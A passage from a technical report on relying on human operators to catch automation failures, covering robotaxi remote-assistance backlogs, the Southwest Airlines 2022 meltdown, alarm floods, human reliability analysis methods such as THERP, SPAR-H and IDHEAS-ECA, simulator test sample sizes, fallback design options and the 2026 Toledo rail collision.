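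The DMV's announcement mentions no minimum number of remote agents. The 30-second limit may force companies to staff their emergency hotlines for a surge, but a company could meet that limit and still leave its cars waiting for remote agents. A car that is waiting for one, or stuck behind another car, may also be unable to leave a closed zone.

Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, driverless taxis stalled again, in the crowds around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. According to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*, some reportedly ran out of battery power, and tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them. Heavy traffic was a large part of the problem, so the incident is weak evidence about whether Waymo's changes would work in a blackout, but it does show that a fleet can jam for more than one reason. The mayor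 asked the state to require companies to show through testing that their cars could handle large public events.

The CPUC has done less. In May its staff asked Waymo how it protected passengers during major disruptions. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) found the reply responsive and approved an expansion of the service. It left road safety to the DMV and made no finding about the blackout. The CPUC's next proposed rules, from Commissioner Matthew Baker in September, dealt with matters such as permits and airports.

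There are no federal standards for remote assistance. In March 2026, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that seven companies, including Waymo, all refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. Without that figure and the average time per answer, nobody outside the companies can do even the simple queue calculation.

### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

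A backlog can also build up over days, which gives skilled operators much more time to deal with it. Just before Christmas 2022, a severe winter storm crossed the United States. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Southwest kept cancelling flights for days after the weather improved. The US Department of Transportation (2023) counted 16,900 cancelled flights and more than two million stranded passengers, and imposed a $140 million penalty on the airline.

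The storm hit Denver and Chicago, two of Southwest's main crew bases, especially hard. Each cancellation left pilots and flight attendants somewhere other than where their next flight began. Southwest had software to reassign them, but it was designed to solve problems with future flights. Cancellations came so quickly that many of the flights were already in the past by the time anyone could repair the crews' schedules. The airline then lost track of some of its crews.

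Experienced schedulers took over and matched crews to aircraft by hand. Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, told employees that the schedulers would make great progress until another disruption undid their work. They nearly finished several times and had to start again. Meanwhile, crew members who were ready to fly waited on the phone for hours to tell the schedulers where they were.

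Rework like this can make a backlog grow even when schedulers solve problems faster than new ones arrive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that schedulers solve 100 crew problems an hour while 80 new ones arrive. Without rework, the backlog would shrink by 20 an hour. If later cancellations undo 30% of their solutions, another 30 problems return each hour, and the backlog grows by 10 an hour instead.

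Southwest finally caught up by cutting its schedule to about a third of normal for several days. This reduced the number of new problems and gave the schedulers fixed flights to plan around. In a later review, the airline put much of the blame on poor preparation for winter weather, such as too little de-icing equipment, while the pilots' union blamed years of neglected technology. Both explanations are plausible, because better equipment would have reduced cancellations and better software would have sped up the recovery. Neither explanation implies that more skilful schedulers could have kept the full timetable going.

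### Alarm floods

In a control room, operators respond to alarms, and a single fault can set off hundreds of them. Engineers call this an alarm flood. Concern about alarm floods dates largely from the Three Mile Island accident, when more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The presidential commission that investigated it (1979) found that the control room had no system for suppressing unimportant alarms.

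A printer recorded the alarms in order, but it fell behind, at one point by more than two and a half hours. With that delay, an operator relying on the printout would have read about the start of the leak too late to prevent damage to the core.

Fewer alarms might not have saved the reactor. The operators checked the temperature in the pipe beyond the stuck valve and found it high, but they attributed this to a valve there that they knew had been leaking for weeks. The many alarms made it harder to question that explanation, but they were not the only reason the operators kept to it.

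Numerical limits came later, after an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people on 24 July 1994. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published guidance on how many alarms an operator can handle. The International Society of Automation followed with a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. Their main limits are:

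| Alarms reaching one operator in ten minutes | What the guidance says |
|---|---|
| About 1 | Acceptable as a long-run average |
| About 2 | The most an operator can manage as a long-run average |
| More than 10 | An alarm flood |
| More than 100, after a fault | Operators will very likely stop using the alarms |

At Milford Haven each operator's share was about 125 alarms in ten minutes. The limits are rules of thumb, since ten alarms from one obvious cause may take less work than three unrelated ones. They are most useful for showing when operators have far too much to handle.

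Averages can mislead here too. A plant with 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes, which looks acceptable even if 100 of them arrive together. The standard therefore also recommends that operators spend less than 1% of their time in alarm floods. But 1% of a year is more than three and a half days, which are likely to include the days when the plant is in most danger. An analyst should take the worst credible event, count the alarms or requests it would produce each minute, and compare that with the number the operators on duty could clear.

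Engineers can reduce a flood of alarms by grouping those that have the same cause. If a pump stops, for example, the software can show that alarm and suppress the low-flow alarms that follow from it. Waymo's blackout regions work in much the same way. But a wrong grouping affects every case inside it. A low-flow alarm may come from a pipe that happened to burst when the pump stopped, and an operator who sees only "pump stopped" will not look for it. Operators therefore need to be able to open the group and see what it contains.

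## Estimating and testing the probability that the operator succeeds

Designers who rely on an operator to step in need to know how often that operator will fail. Suppose an automatic crane at a port mistakes a parked van for clear ground six times a year and starts to lower a container onto it. A supervisor watching by camera can press a stop button. The port can expect to crush about one van a year if the supervisor fails one time in six, and about five if the supervisor fails five times in six.

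Human reliability analysis is the branch of reliability engineering that estimates how likely people are to fail at a safety task. It developed largely in the nuclear industry, where engineers wanted to include operators in the same risk calculations as pumps and valves. Crews face serious accidents too rarely for analysts to count their failures, as they can with pumps, so analysts have had to base their estimates on simulator sessions, laboratory experiments and expert judgement.

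### From a curve to a set of multipliers

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the classic method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. An analyst divides a job into small steps and looks up an error probability for each one. For example, the probability of skipping an item on a short checklist with tick-boxes is 0.001.

Diagnosis does not divide into steps so neatly, so the handbook estimates it mainly from time. Its standard curve gives the chance that a nuclear control-room crew has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event:

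| Time since a compelling sign of trouble | Chance of no correct diagnosis |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 |
| 1 hour | 0.0001 |
| About a day | 0.00001 |

The curve is based mainly on expert judgement, and the handbook's margins of error mean that the true figure at 30 minutes could plausibly be ten times higher or lower. The curve also falls steadily with time, as though every crew kept getting closer to the answer, but the crew at Three Mile Island did not.

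THERP also gives a rule for colleagues who check each other. Suppose two people each miss a fault 1% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 0.01% of the time. But they may be looking at the same display and have the same expectations. For cases of "high dependence", the handbook puts the chance that the second person misses the fault, once the first has missed it, at

(1 + N) / 2,

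where N is the second person's chance of missing it alone. With N at 0.01, this comes to about 0.5, so both people miss the fault 0.5% of the time. That is 50 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests.

A later NRC method, SPAR-H, is quicker to use. It starts with an error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action, then multiplies each by factors for eight conditions, such as stress, training and available time. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, explain that "diagnosis" here covers all the thinking, down to the simple decision to act, so analysts should nearly always include both parts. They define the levels of available time by how much is left over:

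| Available time | Time left over | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Less than none | Failure is certain |
| Barely adequate | None | 10 |
| Nominal | A little | 1 |
| Extra | Less than the time required | 0.1 |
| Expansive | More than the time required | 0.01 |

(For actions, the original 2005 manual is stricter. It asks for five times the time required before an analyst uses 0.1, and 50 times before 0.01.)

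Suppose a crew has 60 minutes to deal with a fault. The action needs 15 minutes, which leaves 45 for a diagnosis that takes 20. The 25 spare minutes exceed the 20 required, so the chance of a failed diagnosis is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Adding 0.001 for the action gives a total of 0.0011. If the alarm sounds 25 minutes later, the crew has exactly 20 minutes for the diagnosis. The chance of a failed diagnosis rises to 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, and the total is also about 0.1. The same crew is therefore roughly 90 times as likely to fail when the alarm is late.

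Such steep steps can mislead analysts. The manual allows the 0.1 multiplier for diagnosis only if the crew has more than 30 minutes, so changing the estimated time from 29 minutes to 31 could cut the error probability tenfold. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts not to rely on time estimates that precise. They also warn against counting one difficulty twice. A complicated job takes longer, but an analyst should not automatically penalise it for both complexity and lack of time.

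Multiplying can also produce impossible answers. A barely adequate time (10), a misleading instrument (50) and high stress (2) multiply to 1,000, which would make the chance of a failed diagnosis 10. SPAR-H therefore applies a correction when three or more conditions are unfavourable:

probability = NM / (N(M − 1) + 1),

where N is the starting probability and M the combined multiplier. The result is 0.91.

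### IDHEAS-ECA in eight steps

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for a single method of human reliability analysis, or for guidance on which method to use when. According to *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions* (Franklin, Grasso and Levine, 2022), the problem was that results could vary significantly between analysts using the same method, and could also vary when the same analysts used another method. The differences were large enough to change a regulatory decision.

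The NRC's answer includes IDHEAS-ECA, which it published in its current form in 2022. The method uses the five functions from the start of this report: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and interteam coordination. Its eight steps might go as follows for the port crane:

1. Describe the scenario. The analyst writes out what happens and when, notes the conditions that make the job easier or harder, and picks out the human action that matters, which is stopping the crane.
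2. Define that action and its critical tasks. Success means that the container stops above the van. The clock starts when the supervisor could first see that the container is heading for the van. A task is critical if failing at it means failing at the whole action.
3. List the functions that each critical task needs. The supervisor has to notice the van, understand that the crane has not allowed for it, decide to stop and press the button. No other team takes part, so coordination drops out.
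4. Choose the factors that make failure more likely. The method has 20, including visibility, training, fatigue and distraction.
5. Calculate Pc, the chance of a failure in thinking or action when there is enough time.
6. Calculate Pt, the chance that the time required exceeds the time available.
7. Combine the two.
8. Examine the uncertainties. The analyst varies the doubtful inputs, checks whether one failure would make another more likely, and records the reasons for each choice.

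The formula for step 7 is

error probability = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

To succeed, the operator must have enough time and make no fatal mistake. Pt is based on people working at a normal pace. The extra risk of mistakes when they hurry belongs in Pc.

To find Pc, the analyst gives each function up to three base values, for the quality of the information, the familiarity of the scenario and the complexity of the task. Even in ideal conditions, the NRC sets a minimum of 0.0001 for detection and action and 0.001 for the other three functions. Appendix B of its report lists much higher values for harder conditions. These are for understanding, and the values for decisionmaking are the same:

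| Condition | Base error probability |
|---|---|
| Information temporarily incomplete | 0.005 |
| A small part of the key information missing | 0.05 |
| A key indication missing or masked | 0.2 |
| Key information misleading or inaccurate | 0.3 |
| Scenario rare, but covered in training | 0.01 |
| Scenario unfamiliar | 0.1 |
| Scenario extremely rare, with no plan or mental model | 0.3 |

The method combines base values in the same way as Pc and Pt. If the key information is misleading and the scenario is unfamiliar, the base value for understanding is 1 − (1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.1), or 0.37. The analyst then adjusts it for the other 17 factors, each of which has a weight:

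chance that the function fails = base × (1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …) / R.

Each w is a weight, and R is a recovery factor, which is more than 1 if the crew will have a later chance to find and correct the mistake. Time pressure has a weight of 2 for understanding, so with no chance of recovery it doubles 0.37 to 0.74.

Training can have a very large weight. If a crew has not learned to look for confirming evidence before dismissing critical data, the weight for understanding is 10. When information is temporarily incomplete, this raises the chance of failure from 0.005 to 0.05, so good training makes a crew ten times as reliable. But when the key information is misleading, even a well-trained crew starts at 0.3. (Applying the weight of 10 there would give 3, which is not a probability at all.)

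The value of 0.3 implies that skilled operators will usually compensate for misleading information if they have enough time and nothing else is wrong, so it does not support the claim that they cannot.

### What four seconds can do to a skilled operator

Suppose an ordinary supervisor of the port crane needs 8 seconds on average to stop it, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds. A skilled one needs 6, with a standard deviation of 2. If both the time required and the time available follow a normal distribution, then

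Pt = 1 − Φ((A − Q) / √(a² + q²)).

A and Q are the average times available and required, a and q are the standard deviations of those times, and Φ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below the value in brackets.

If the time available averages 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2, the value in the outer brackets for the skilled supervisor is (10 − 6) / √(4 + 4), or about 1.41. About 92% of a normal distribution lies below that, so Pt is about 0.08. If the camera shows the van later, so that the time available averages 4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1, the value becomes (4 − 6) / √(1 + 4), or about −0.89, and Pt rises to about 0.81.

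For the total, let Pc be 0.1 for both supervisors, which is the base value for understanding an unfamiliar scenario:

| Supervisor | Average time available | Pt | Total error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 seconds | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Skilled | 10 seconds | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary | 4 seconds | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Skilled | 4 seconds | 0.81 | 0.83 |

With 10 seconds, skill more than halves the chance of failure. With 4 seconds, the skilled supervisor still does better, but fails with probability 0.83. Training that eliminated every mistake in thinking and action would only reduce that probability to 0.81, because nearly all the failures come from lack of time.

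If an earlier warning raised the average time available from 10 seconds to 13, the same formula would give the ordinary supervisor about the same Pt as the skilled one has now. The port could therefore either train every supervisor to the higher standard or add three seconds to the time available, perhaps by lowering containers more slowly.

These estimates assume that the time available and the time required are unrelated. In practice, the failures that give the least warning may also be the hardest to understand. If the two times had a correlation of −0.5, the skilled supervisor's Pt with 10 seconds would rise from 0.08 to about 0.12.

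Normal distributions are convenient, but they allow negative times and are symmetrical. Most crews take close to a typical time, but a few take far longer, so the NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for the time required, because it has a longer tail on the slow side. Using lognormal distributions for both times in the crane example changes the four values of Pt only slightly, to 0.26, 0.08, 0.93 and 0.83.

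The choice of distribution matters much more when failure is rare. In an NRC example, half the crews finish within 20 minutes and 95% within 24, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. If both times are lognormal, Pt is 0.0029. If the time available instead follows a Weibull distribution through the same two points, Pt is 0.025, nearly nine times as high. If the analyst treats the time available as exactly 30 minutes, Pt is 0.00013. Anyone who quotes a very small Pt should therefore say which distributions they assumed.

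### How far to trust the estimates

The most basic criticism, which the NRC acknowledges, is that the data are sparse. Its staff filled gaps by interpolation and judgement. Where research suggested that a factor does harm but gave no numbers, they used a weight of 1.1 as a placeholder. A shortage of staff is one such factor, so it raises each error probability by only 10%. An analyst who applied that to a company answering requests from driverless taxis would badly underestimate the effect of a surge, unless they also added the time spent in the queue to the time required. By contrast, poor scheduling and prioritisation of work has a weight of 50 for understanding, based on the estimates of three experts.

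Critics also point out that analysts disagree. Researchers tested this in the International HRA Empirical Study, at a nuclear simulator in Halden, Norway. Fourteen licensed crews went through simulated accidents, while more than a dozen teams of analysts predicted the crews' performance without seeing the results. Forester, Dang and colleagues summarized the study's lessons in 2014.

In one accident scenario, a tube broke inside a steam generator. With the usual indications, 13 of the 14 crews identified and isolated the damaged generator within the 20-minute limit. In a harder version, a broken steam line masked the fault and the usual radiation readings were missing. Only seven crews met the limit in that version, although it was extended to 25 minutes.

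The study also recreated the fault that misled the operators at Three Mile Island. A relief valve leaked, and the crews had five minutes to order the backup valve shut. Seven crews saw an indicator that wrongly showed the relief valve closed, and all of them failed. The other seven saw an indicator that correctly showed it open, and all of them succeeded. All the crews were licensed professionals with the same controls and deadline, so the difference in the indicator is by far the best explanation.

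Seven failures out of seven is a much higher rate than IDHEAS-ECA's base value of 0.3 for misleading information, but the two do not necessarily conflict, because 0.3 applies when the crew has enough time. The valve appeared to be shut, so the crews had little reason to suspect it, and they had only five minutes to find out. An analyst would have to include much of that difficulty in Pt.

The analysts' predictions were mixed. Their estimates for the same action could differ by a factor of 100 or more, and they often failed to foresee how the crews would go wrong. The study found no method that was clearly best, and it had too few crews to measure the accuracy of each estimate very precisely. Seven failures among 14 crews are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 23% to 77%.

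A second study, which Forester, Liao and colleagues reported in 2016, separated the effect of the analysts from the effect of their methods. Nine teams made predictions for crews at an American plant's simulator, with at least two teams using each of four methods. Teams using the same method still disagreed substantially. Only four crews took part, so the study is weak evidence of which estimates were right, but it is good evidence of disagreement, because researchers can measure that without any crews.

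An older study, published by Barry Kirwan and colleagues in 1997, had more encouraging results. In it, 30 British analysts used THERP or one of two other methods to estimate error probabilities that the researchers already knew. About 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 38% were within a factor of three. That is accurate enough to tell a likely failure from a very unlikely one, but not to decide whether an operator meets a limit of 0.01 when the estimate is 0.005.

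The NRC replies that much of the disagreement arises before any calculation. Analysts picture the scenario differently, so they choose different tasks and factors. The first four steps of IDHEAS-ECA deal with these differences. Franklin and colleagues report, without giving figures, that NRC staff who applied the method found a significant improvement in agreement between analysts. This is promising, but the NRC was judging its own method. In a 2019 trial, six analysts skipped the early steps and went straight to the software. The NRC says the trial neither verified nor validated the method.

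The NRC is responding to the sparse data by collecting more. Its SACADA database records how crews perform in simulator training, and researchers in South Korea and at Halden collect similar results. The NRC also wants to replace its single values with ranges that narrow as evidence accumulates. More data should improve the figures for situations that crews train for, but will help less with the rare misidentifications that nobody has simulated.

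The numbers may also transfer poorly outside nuclear plants. Nuclear crews hold licences, work in teams, follow detailed procedures and often have many minutes to respond. SPAR-H's 30-minute rule makes no sense for a driver, because the original manual would give no credit for extra diagnosis time even if the driver had 20 seconds for a takeover that needs two.

The NRC suggests that its newer method could work in other industries because it covers a wide range of conditions. Franklin and colleagues took a step in that direction by applying it to workers who must flee a chemical release at a nuclear fuel plant. They assumed the workers had exactly 60 seconds to get out, but the NRC's guidance says that using a single value underestimates Pt, since some releases will spread faster than others.

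Air traffic researchers instead adapted an existing method to controllers' work and added data from their own field. This seems the better approach for road vehicles and air defence too. The structure of IDHEAS-ECA transfers easily, because drivers and missile crews also have to notice, understand, decide and act in time. But an analyst who borrows its numbers should treat them as guesses until tests on those operators support them.

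Even rough estimates can help designers compare options. If an analyst overestimates how fast supervisors understand a problem, the mistake will affect the estimates for both a new alarm and a new training course, so the analyst may still rank the two correctly. An absolute claim, such as "the operator will prevent 99% of these accidents", is much harder to justify without a test.

### Testing operators in a simulator

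In a simulator test, real operators use realistic displays and controls while testers make the software fail and count how often the operators prevent the harm. The NRC already expects this kind of test, called integrated system validation, for new control rooms. The result depends heavily on how the testers set up the test.

Testers should introduce failures without warning. Airline pilots respond less reliably to emergencies they do not expect, so a session that consists of one failure after another will overestimate the operators' probability of success. For the port crane, testers could have each supervisor work a normal shift in the simulator, with the failure at a random point or not at all. The shifts without a failure also show how often supervisors stop the crane when nothing is wrong, which matters because a supervisor who stopped it at every opportunity would otherwise get a perfect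 score.

Airport security tests screeners during real work. Software inserts fictional images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags and records whether the screener spots them. Screeners do not know which pictures will contain one, and each screener can face hundreds of tests a year. The method suits tasks in which a simulated problem does no harm. It would be unsafe, for example, to test pilots by feeding a false airspeed to an airliner with passengers on board.

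The test crews should represent the people who will do the job. A manufacturer's test pilots know the system unusually well, and volunteers may be more motivated than their colleagues. Picking names at random from the roster avoids both problems, as long as the roster includes new recruits and night-shift staff. Operators who will work alone should be tested alone.

Tests should use equipment in the condition it is likely to be in when the failure occurs. Testers might dirty one of the crane's cameras, delay the video by half a second and add the other alarms that the fault would trigger. Boeing's simulator tests for the 737 MAX left out the sensor failure and its alerts, so the pilots in the simulator had a much easier problem than the crews who crashed.

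Finally, before the first session, the testers should write down what counts as success, how long the operator has, how many failures they will accept and when they may exclude a result. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain a failure away by saying that the supervisor was tired, misunderstood the instructions or would have pressed the button a second later. Supervisors at real ports also get tired, so the testers should count a tired supervisor's failure unless they agreed beforehand to exclude such cases.

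For the crane, success might mean that the container stops at least a metre above the van. Pressing the button would not be enough, and supervisors who never responded would count as failures.

### How many crews are enough

Suppose 30 crews take the test and all of them succeed. This is good news, but the true failure rate need not be close to zero. If it were 10%, the chance that all 30 crews would succeed is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. That is unlikely but quite possible. The highest failure rate that the result does not rule out at 95% confidence is

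1 − 0.05^(1/n),

where n is the number of crews. With 30 crews this is 9.5%, so a perfect score still allows a true failure rate of about 10%. A handy approximation is 3/n.

Stricter requirements need far more crews. The table shows how many must take part to demonstrate a given failure rate at 95% confidence:

| Failures in the test | Crews needed to show a rate below 10% | Crews needed to show a rate below 1% |
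|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

The testers have to choose a row in advance. If one of 29 crews fails and they then add 17 more to try to meet the second row, they have given themselves two chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

A small test can also reject a good system. If the true failure rate is only 2%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 30 crews will fail. A designer who believes in the system may therefore prefer to test 61 crews and allow up to two failures.

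Testing the same crews several times is cheaper but less informative. A crew that handles one failure well will probably handle the next one well too, and after the first it will be expecting trouble. If ten crews each face three failures, and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.5, the 30 trials provide only about as much information as 15 independent ones. Even if the crews handle all 30 failures successfully, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%.

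Testers can learn more from the same crews by recording how long each one took. If the limit is 10 seconds, it is more reassuring for 30 crews to succeed in about five seconds each than in nine. An analyst can also use the times to find the average and spread needed to calculate Pt, and to recalculate it if a design change alters the warning. But 30 crews will seldom include the very slowest, so the analyst still has to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution.

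None of this removes the difference between a simulator and real work. The 10% limit applies only to crews like those in the test, facing failures the testers chose and knowing that nobody would be hurt. They could perform worse on an ordinary night, after months without a fault.

Designers sometimes need a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take 2,995 crews with no failures, which is more than most industries could find, so the claim has to rest partly on a model. A modest test can still show that a model is badly wrong. If an analyst predicts an error probability of 0.001 and two of 30 crews fail, the prediction is very hard to defend, because if it were correct, two or more failures would occur in fewer than one in 2,000 such tests.

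## Choosing what the system should do when it cannot rely on the operator

If tests show that operators fail too often, designers have to change the system. They can give operators something that was missing, such as evidence, time, a working control or practice, or they can stop relying on operators altogether.

| Option | What it repairs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors and cross-checks | Evidence that the software is wrong | One cause misleads all the sensors |
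| Software that reports doubt early | Time | Too many false alarms, or no alarm when the software is confidently wrong |
| Gradual loss of function | Time, and the amount of work that arrives at once | The operator doesn't notice the decline |
| Safe state | Time | Stopping is dangerous in itself, or the danger comes with restarting |
| Practised manual mode | Control and skill | People can't handle the normal volume of work |
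| Automatic recovery | Nothing, because it does not need the operator | It acts on a wrong reading before anyone can stop it |
| Not deploying | Nothing, because nobody has to rely on the operator | People lose the benefits and may keep a more dangerous method |

Designers can combine these. On the port crane, for instance, a second sensor could detect the van, and the crane could then stop by itself and wait for the supervisor.

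### Better evidence and more time

Two sensors that disagree show that something is wrong, but not which of them is right. That is enough if the system can safely do nothing. Boeing's redesigned software for the 737 MAX, for example, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off when they disagree. A system that has to keep working needs at least three sensors, so that it can follow the majority. If each is wrong with probability p, and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong with probability

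3p² (1 − p) + p³.

With p at 1% and independent errors, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If the sensors are cameras and one error in ten has a cause that affects all of them, such as fog, that rises to about 0.12%, and shared causes account for roughly four-fifths of it. A fourth camera would barely help, but a radar might help a great deal.

Software can also give the operator more time by signalling uncertainty before it fails. The Uber test car in Tempe first changed its classification of Elaine Herzberg 5.2 seconds before the impact, but the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. An alert at the first change would have given an attentive operator about 3.8 seconds to react, after allowing for braking. However, the software probably reclassified harmless objects often, so operators might have learned to ignore an alert that sounded at every change.

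A continuous display avoids some of this. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend icons and pop-up messages for simple, predictable conditions, and graphs that stay on the screen for complex and uncertain ones. With a graph of the software's confidence, an operator could see the confidence falling before it reached any alarm threshold. The graph would not have helped the Patriot crew in Kuwait if the software had classified the Tornado as a missile with high confidence.

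Gradual loss of function gives operators time and spares them from taking over everything at once. For example, a car that loses sight of the lane markings could slow down and keep its distance from the traffic ahead while the driver takes the wheel. Bainbridge worried that gradual decline hides faults, so the system should announce the decline as soon as it begins. But partial failures also create more modes for operators to understand. Five functions that can each be on or off give 32 combinations, and few crews could practise them all.

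In a practised manual mode, people regularly do the work themselves, which restores and maintains their skill, using controls that still work when the software fails. They usually can't handle the normal load this way. In the UK air traffic failure, staff working by hand could handle less than a tenth of it, so a manual mode also needs a plan for turning work away.

A safe state can give people hours instead of seconds to respond, but only if the system can reach it from wherever the fault occurs, stay there without causing harm, and leave it safely. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and hundreds of stopped driverless taxis can block city streets, as happened with Waymo's backlog. Trains can stop on their own track and wait, but in Spain in 2026 the danger came when people restarted trains that automatic braking had stopped.

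### The Toledo collision of 28 October 2026

On the high-speed line from Madrid to Seville, the LZB system continuously supervises the trains' speed and can apply their brakes. At 8.31 a.m. on 28 October, a communication fault between computers at Urda, in the province of Toledo, shut LZB down along 63 kilometres of track. Six trains stopped automatically. At 8.53, one of them, an AVE run by the state operator Renfe, ran into the back of a stationary train run by the private company Iryo, killing 69 people.

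In between, controllers at Madrid's Atocha station had switched to a backup system of lineside signals and begun restarting trains by telephone. La Voz de Galicia's *Los documentos que prueban el error en el protocolo ferroviario* (2026) compares two of the numbered forms they could dictate to drivers. LZB3 was the form to use if another train occupied the section ahead. It told the driver to run "on sight", which means slowly enough to stop for anything visible and never above 40 km/h. The controller gave the AVE's driver LZB4, which told the driver to reset the equipment and continue at normal speed, up to 200 km/h.

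The recorded calls in Sur in English's *Urda accident AVE train driver received instructions to 'resume at normal speed'* (2026) and the train movements in Sur in English's *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (2026) give this sequence:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.31 | LZB fails, and the AVE's driver reports the loss |
| 8.36 | The controller tells him to resume at normal speed. He asks, "At normal speed?" and the controller says yes |
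| 8.41 | The Iryo's driver, stopped at the signal before Urda, receives the same instruction but cannot restart |
| About 8.43 | The AVE begins to move |
| 8.48 | The Iryo's driver reports that she is still stopped |
| 8.51 | The AVE is near kilometre 111, travelling at about 236 km/h |
| 8.53 | It hits the Iryo at kilometre 118.8 |

Preliminary estimates of the trains' movements and speeds give a rough idea of how long the controllers had to act. Igea (2026), in *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off*, puts the stopping distance of a high-speed train at 3 kilometres from 250 km/h. At kilometre 111 the AVE had nearly 8 kilometres left, so the controllers could still have prevented the collision if they had called its driver within about a minute and said to brake. They had roughly four minutes in total, counting from the Iryo driver's call at 8.48.

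There was evidence in the AVE's cab too. According to La Voz de Galicia, the display showed a target speed of zero when LZB failed, which under the drivers' rulebook means that the section ahead is occupied. The driver reported this to Atocha and questioned the order, but the person who answered was the one who had given it.

An Iryo driver about 50 kilometres away received a similar order and objected that it could not be normal running. The controller agreed and corrected it, according to the minister's account in *Toledo train crash* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026). Both drivers noticed something odd. The main difference is that the first driver asked a question, while the Iryo driver stated what the order should have been, although they may not have had the same information.

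### What the inquiry has not established

Sur in English's *Spain's Transport Minister directly blames Atocha control centre for deadly train crash* (2026) reports that Óscar Puente, then the transport minister, said the controllers could see both trains on their screens and broke two basic rules by sending the AVE forward. He also said that once they had cleared the Iryo to leave, its signal and the one before it turned green, and the AVE then passed the earlier signal. The remaining automatic protection, which checks trains only at certain points, therefore gave no warning. A day or two earlier he had spoken of a red light, which is a good reason to treat early accounts with caution.

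AITAT, the independent authority investigating the accident, has not endorsed the minister's explanation. Sur in English's *Spain train crash first official report* (2026) reports that AITAT's first note ruled nothing out and referred to a "chain of faults, instructions and actions". At that point, investigators had not yet interviewed the drivers or controllers, and they still had to establish what the controllers knew about the trains' positions and why the remaining protections did not prevent the collision. Igea adds that it is unclear whether any alarm sounded in the control centre.

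Sáiz-Pardo reports that the police are also examining whether controllers were under pressure to keep trains moving. The unions blame old equipment and a shortage of staff. AITAT has about a year to publish its final report. In early December it was still gathering evidence, and six of the 15 posts in its railway branch were vacant, according to El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026).

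Pressure is plausible because the safe state caused long delays and trains entered it often. Three weeks before the collision, Iryo's chief executive told the Spanish Senate that loss of LZB was the most frequent problem on the line and that trains took a long time to get going again (El Periódico de Ceuta, *El AVE chocó contra el Iryo a al menos 160 km/h*). La Voz de Galicia's *La investigación de Urda enfría la tesis de Puente* (2026) reports 170 LZB incidents in 2026 up to the accident, more than one every two days. Thirteen of them affected this stretch. These figures also make it less likely that the restart procedure failed because it was unfamiliar, although they don't show how often any one controller had used it.

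### A safer way to restart

Within days, Renfe and Adif, the state company that manages the track, changed the restart rules. Under the new rules, a driver who loses LZB must stop, check by telephone that the section ahead is empty, and then run on sight at no more than 40 km/h as far as a named signal. The driver must refuse to move if the controller gives a higher speed (El Español's *Renfe refuerza la seguridad en el AVE Madrid-Sevilla*, 2026). On 7 November AITAT recommended running on sight whenever trains restart on the backup signals, until the authorities have revised their procedures (laSexta's *La AITAT aboga por implantar la marcha a la vista*).

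The speed limit is the most valuable part, because it protects the train even if the controller is wrong about the track ahead. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. A train that needs 2 kilometres to stop from 200 km/h needs about 80 metres from 40 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the driver brakes. A collision at 40 km/h also has a twenty-fifth of the energy of one at 200 km/h. The old rules already required this speed when the section was occupied, but they relied on the controller to choose the right form. The new rules remove that choice, but they make delays longer after every failure.

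Spain's rail safety agency has also told track managers to have a second person check critical orders, according to El Español's *Seguridad Ferroviaria impulsa la doble validación en el control del tráfico* (2026). This may help less than it seems to. If LZB failed 170 times a year, and controllers sent a train at normal speed towards an occupied section after one failure in 1,000, that error would happen about once in six years. If the second person looked at the same screen after hearing a colleague's conclusion, the "high dependence" rule from THERP implies that they would catch only about half of the errors, so one would get through about every 12 years. If they instead worked out the trains' positions separately and missed one error in 100, one would get through about every 600 years. The second person should therefore do the check before hearing the first person's conclusion.

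### Taking the operator out of the last few seconds

People can make a restart safer by taking longer over it, but a fighter pilot diving at the ground doesn't have that option. According to US Air Force figures, flying into the ground accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses but three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Warnings did not solve this problem, because some of the pilots were disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious. No training can enable an unconscious pilot to use evidence, time or controls.

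The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in 2014, does not need the pilot to respond. It continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system waits until almost the last moment when it could still recover, then rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

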